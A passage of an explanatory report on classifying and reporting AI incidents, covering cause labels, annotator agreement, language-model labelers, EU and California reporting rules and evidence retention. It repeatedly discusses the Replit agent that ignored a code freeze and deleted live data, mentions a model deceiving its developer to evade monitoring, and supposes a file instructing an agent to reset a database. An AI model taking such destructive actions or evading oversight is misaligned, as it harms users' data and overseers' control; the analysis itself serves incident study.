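Only the first row would help Replit's engineers decide what to repair. The MIT labels would be the same if the model had never seen the instruction, or if a faulty tool had turned a harmless command into a deletion. The labels are better for separating accidents from misuse. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tags 51% of incidents as intentional, which makes sense because the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. The timing label is much less informative, since only 2% of incidents happened before release. It also doesn't record when somebody introduced the fault. For example, Replit had chosen to use one database for development and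 live data before the agent deleted anything.

The AI Incident Database offers all three sets of labels because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that no set covers the whole database. In 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had Georgetown labels and 188 had labels for goals, methods and failures.

### "Known" and "potential"

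To label a cause under Pittaras and McGregor's system, an annotator starts with the AI's goal, which is usually clear from the news. The annotator then uses expert knowledge and the methods and failures recorded for earlier incidents with the same goal to infer the likely method, and then the likely failures. Each label is marked "known" if the annotator is nearly certain of it, or "potential" if less certain but still more than a wild guess. The annotator also links it to a passage in a report and can explain the reasoning.

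In the Replit case, the agent's access to live data is a known cause, because the chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted some of that data. Any cause recorded for the model ignoring the freeze is at best potential, because the only public explanation came from the agent.

Researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise labeled the first 41 incidents this way, giving each an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failures. Of the roughly 304 labels, 51.32% were only potential. The share was probably higher for causes, because goals are nearly always known. If all of the roughly 49 goals were known, about 61% of the methods and failures were only potential.

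An annotator may list two failures because both contributed to an incident, or because either one alone could explain it. The labels look the same in both cases, so a reader has to check the comments to find out which the annotator meant. The 3.78 therefore doesn't mean that each incident had nearly four causes.

Using earlier incidents as a guide is sensible but can spread mistakes. Suppose an annotator guesses that biased training data caused a translation error. The next annotator finds that guess while labeling another translation error and repeats it, and soon ten incidents have the same label. Someone who counts the labels will see a strong pattern, even though they all came from one guess.

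Even the label "known" describes only the annotator's confidence. After the 2021 Tesla crash in Texas, an annotator could reasonably have labeled the claim that nobody was driving as "known", although it was false.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident View* also shows a confidence level for each incident, but it applies to a language model's classification of the incident based on the reports. High confidence that the classification matches what an article describes can be justified even if the article gives the wrong cause.

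### Facts that nobody can recover

The AI Incident Database's editors often lack technical facts that a company has but hasn't published. Paeth and colleagues distinguish these from facts that nobody can obtain. A company's logs may be incomplete or destroyed, or customers may have changed a system or connected it to others in ways its developer never saw. Requiring companies to report incidents would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

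Sometimes no record can show what would have happened without the AI. If a bank employee follows a program's advice and refuses a loan, the logs may show what the program recommended, but not whether the employee would have refused anyway.

In a long-running incident, a cause that was correct at first may also fail to explain later harm, because the company may have replaced the model or added safeguards. Some incidents involve no technical failure. If someone makes a convincing deepfake to deceive voters, the software did what its user wanted, so no cause on a list of technical failures fits.

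### Do annotators agree?

Georgetown has two people classify each incident independently. The editors report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences for attacks on AI systems. Three of the researchers labeled five incidents, and the study compared their labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels in common by the number of distinct labels used. The average was 0.71, or about five shared labels out of every seven, and the scores for individual incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The researchers disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so scores on the two can't be compared directly.

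ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist people with this work. That conclusion may not hold for current models.

Other tests had better results, though each used different labels. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to identify how people and organizations responded to harm. On 200 incidents, the model matched the human labels for 87% of actions and 79% of the parties involved. The human coders' reliability was 93% for actions and 90% for parties.

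The strongest result comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 9,001 incidents by type of risk, who suffered the harm, where it arose and which organizations provided or used the system. On 100 of them, its agreement with a human coder had a kappa of 0.92. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately labeled a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90 over three runs) but less consistently on which organization used the system (0.66 to 0.84). Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person.

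In an MIT test of causal labels in June 2026, two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each label. Their independent ratings of harm severity had a kappa of only 0.31, on a version of this agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses. All eight language models tested did better than the human baseline on the causal categories.

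This result is less impressive than it sounds because MIT compared the experts with each other but compared the models with the experts' final answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each expert independently gets it right 80% of the time. Two experts will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussion produces the right answer, a model that is right 80% of the time will match it 80% of the time. The model will appear to beat the experts even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

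The causal categories are also easy to match. Almost every incident in the tracker arose after release, so a model that always answers "after release" will usually be right on one of the three labels. MIT measured the share of exact matches on these labels and did not correct for chance.

The models were much worse at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. MIT improved the instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on every set of labels. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

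Annotators can also agree perfectly on a label that leaves out the cause. For *Evaluation Blindness*, the author and an engineer at Meta separately classified 20 incidents and gave the same answer every time. In two incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, which created legal liability. Both annotators classified these by the liability rather than by the invention that caused it.

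None of these studies tested whether annotators can identify a technical cause that an investigation later confirmed. Researchers could test this by giving people and models only the first week's news about cases like the 2021 Tesla crash and comparing their labels with the investigators' findings. They would need models whose training data didn't include the findings, or cases too recent to appear in that data.

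### When official forms ask for a cause

Companies have much better evidence than news editors, but they seldom volunteer it. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of US-listed companies and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Governments have begun to require reports of some serious incidents, and they must decide how much to ask about causes at the start.

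According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and the root cause is left to a final report. The OECD's proposed framework calls for more detail from the outset, including whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It has categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse, and room to describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

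Grok's posts about Hitler show why the EU's approach is safer. The first explanation, given on the day of the posts, pointed to training, but later that week xAI blamed old instructions in the prompt. A detailed form completed on the first day would probably have recorded a fault in the model. The EU's form would have recorded the same guess, but as a likely cause that the company still had to confirm.

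Open questions have a weakness too, because a company can answer them with "a technical issue". With the OECD's categories, it would at least have to choose. A form could combine the two approaches by listing categories and having the company mark each choice as known or potential.

The deadlines for a first report are short:

| Rule | Time after the company learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents |
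| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| California, frontier models | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days for other critical safety incidents |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a company has to report an incident once it finds a "reasonable likelihood" of a link between its system and the harm, or, if someone has died, as soon as it suspects one. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a schedule of updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

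The high-risk rule took effect on August 2, 2026, but it probably covers few systems so far. In July the EU postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported. *Article 113* of the EU AI Act also postpones the definition of those systems, so until then it is unclear which of them the reporting duty could cover. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

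California's law is in force, and a similar one in New York takes effect in 2027. Both cover only the largest developers and extreme events, such as a death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. A decline in the quality of a coding assistant's answers wouldn't qualify under any of these laws.

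Public trackers may gain little from the reports that companies do file, because neither the EU nor California requires authorities to publish them, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Companies may also be less frank about causes if a regulator can punish them for what they report. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that reporting systems in other industries rarely both encourage learning and hold companies responsible. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which pilots and others have more reason to trust because NASA doesn't regulate airlines.

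### What investigators need to keep

A company's first response to a failure can destroy the evidence of its cause. If engineers restore an old version and delete the faulty one, nobody can test the faulty one again. Under the EU rule, a company must tell the authorities before it alters a high-risk system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. The company can still repair the system, but the authorities have a chance to ask for a copy first.

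The Commission's form also asks for serial numbers and software versions. These identify a medical device well, but they may not be enough for an online service. When Anthropic's routing software sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, affected and unaffected customers were using the same version of Claude, so investigators would have needed to know which server answered each request.

AI agents require more records because they take many steps and use outside tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look beyond the last person to make a mistake. They divide possible causes into the system's properties, the circumstances it was working in, and errors such as misinterpreting a request. Each would require different evidence in the Replit case. The explanations below are only possibilities.

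| Type of cause | Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training made the model too willing to act without permission | Repeated runs of the same model with the same conversation |
| Circumstances | A file or tool description told the agent to reset the database | Everything the agent read before the deletion, and its permissions |
| Error in the task | The model took the live database for a test copy | The commands it ran, the results it received and any reasoning it wrote beforehand |

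Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an apology afterwards, because the user's reaction can't have shaped it. It still may not reveal everything that influenced the model. If the model mentions a "test database" in its reasoning, investigators should check whether it had received any information suggesting that the database was for testing.

Bieringer and colleagues would also record the exact model version, the system prompt, the hardware, who had access to each part, and which protections were in place but failed. They keep separate records for incidents and for the weaknesses behind them. A weakness can be linked to many incidents and an incident to several weaknesses, so editors don't have to choose a single cause. Some early readers found the form bureaucratic and said it included fields for facts that the person reporting wouldn't know.

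Organizational records matter as well. Replit's logs could show that its agent had permission to change live data, but investigators would need design documents, risk assessments and approvals to learn why the company had allowed it.

Companies have to save most of this before they know that anything has gone wrong, which conflicts with users' privacy. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A company could keep version numbers, settings and server records for every session, but keep the text only for conversations that users report. That would probably be enough to trace a routing fault like Anthropic's. It wouldn't reveal a harmful instruction hidden in a file an agent had read, unless the user noticed the damage and reported it before the company deleted the text.
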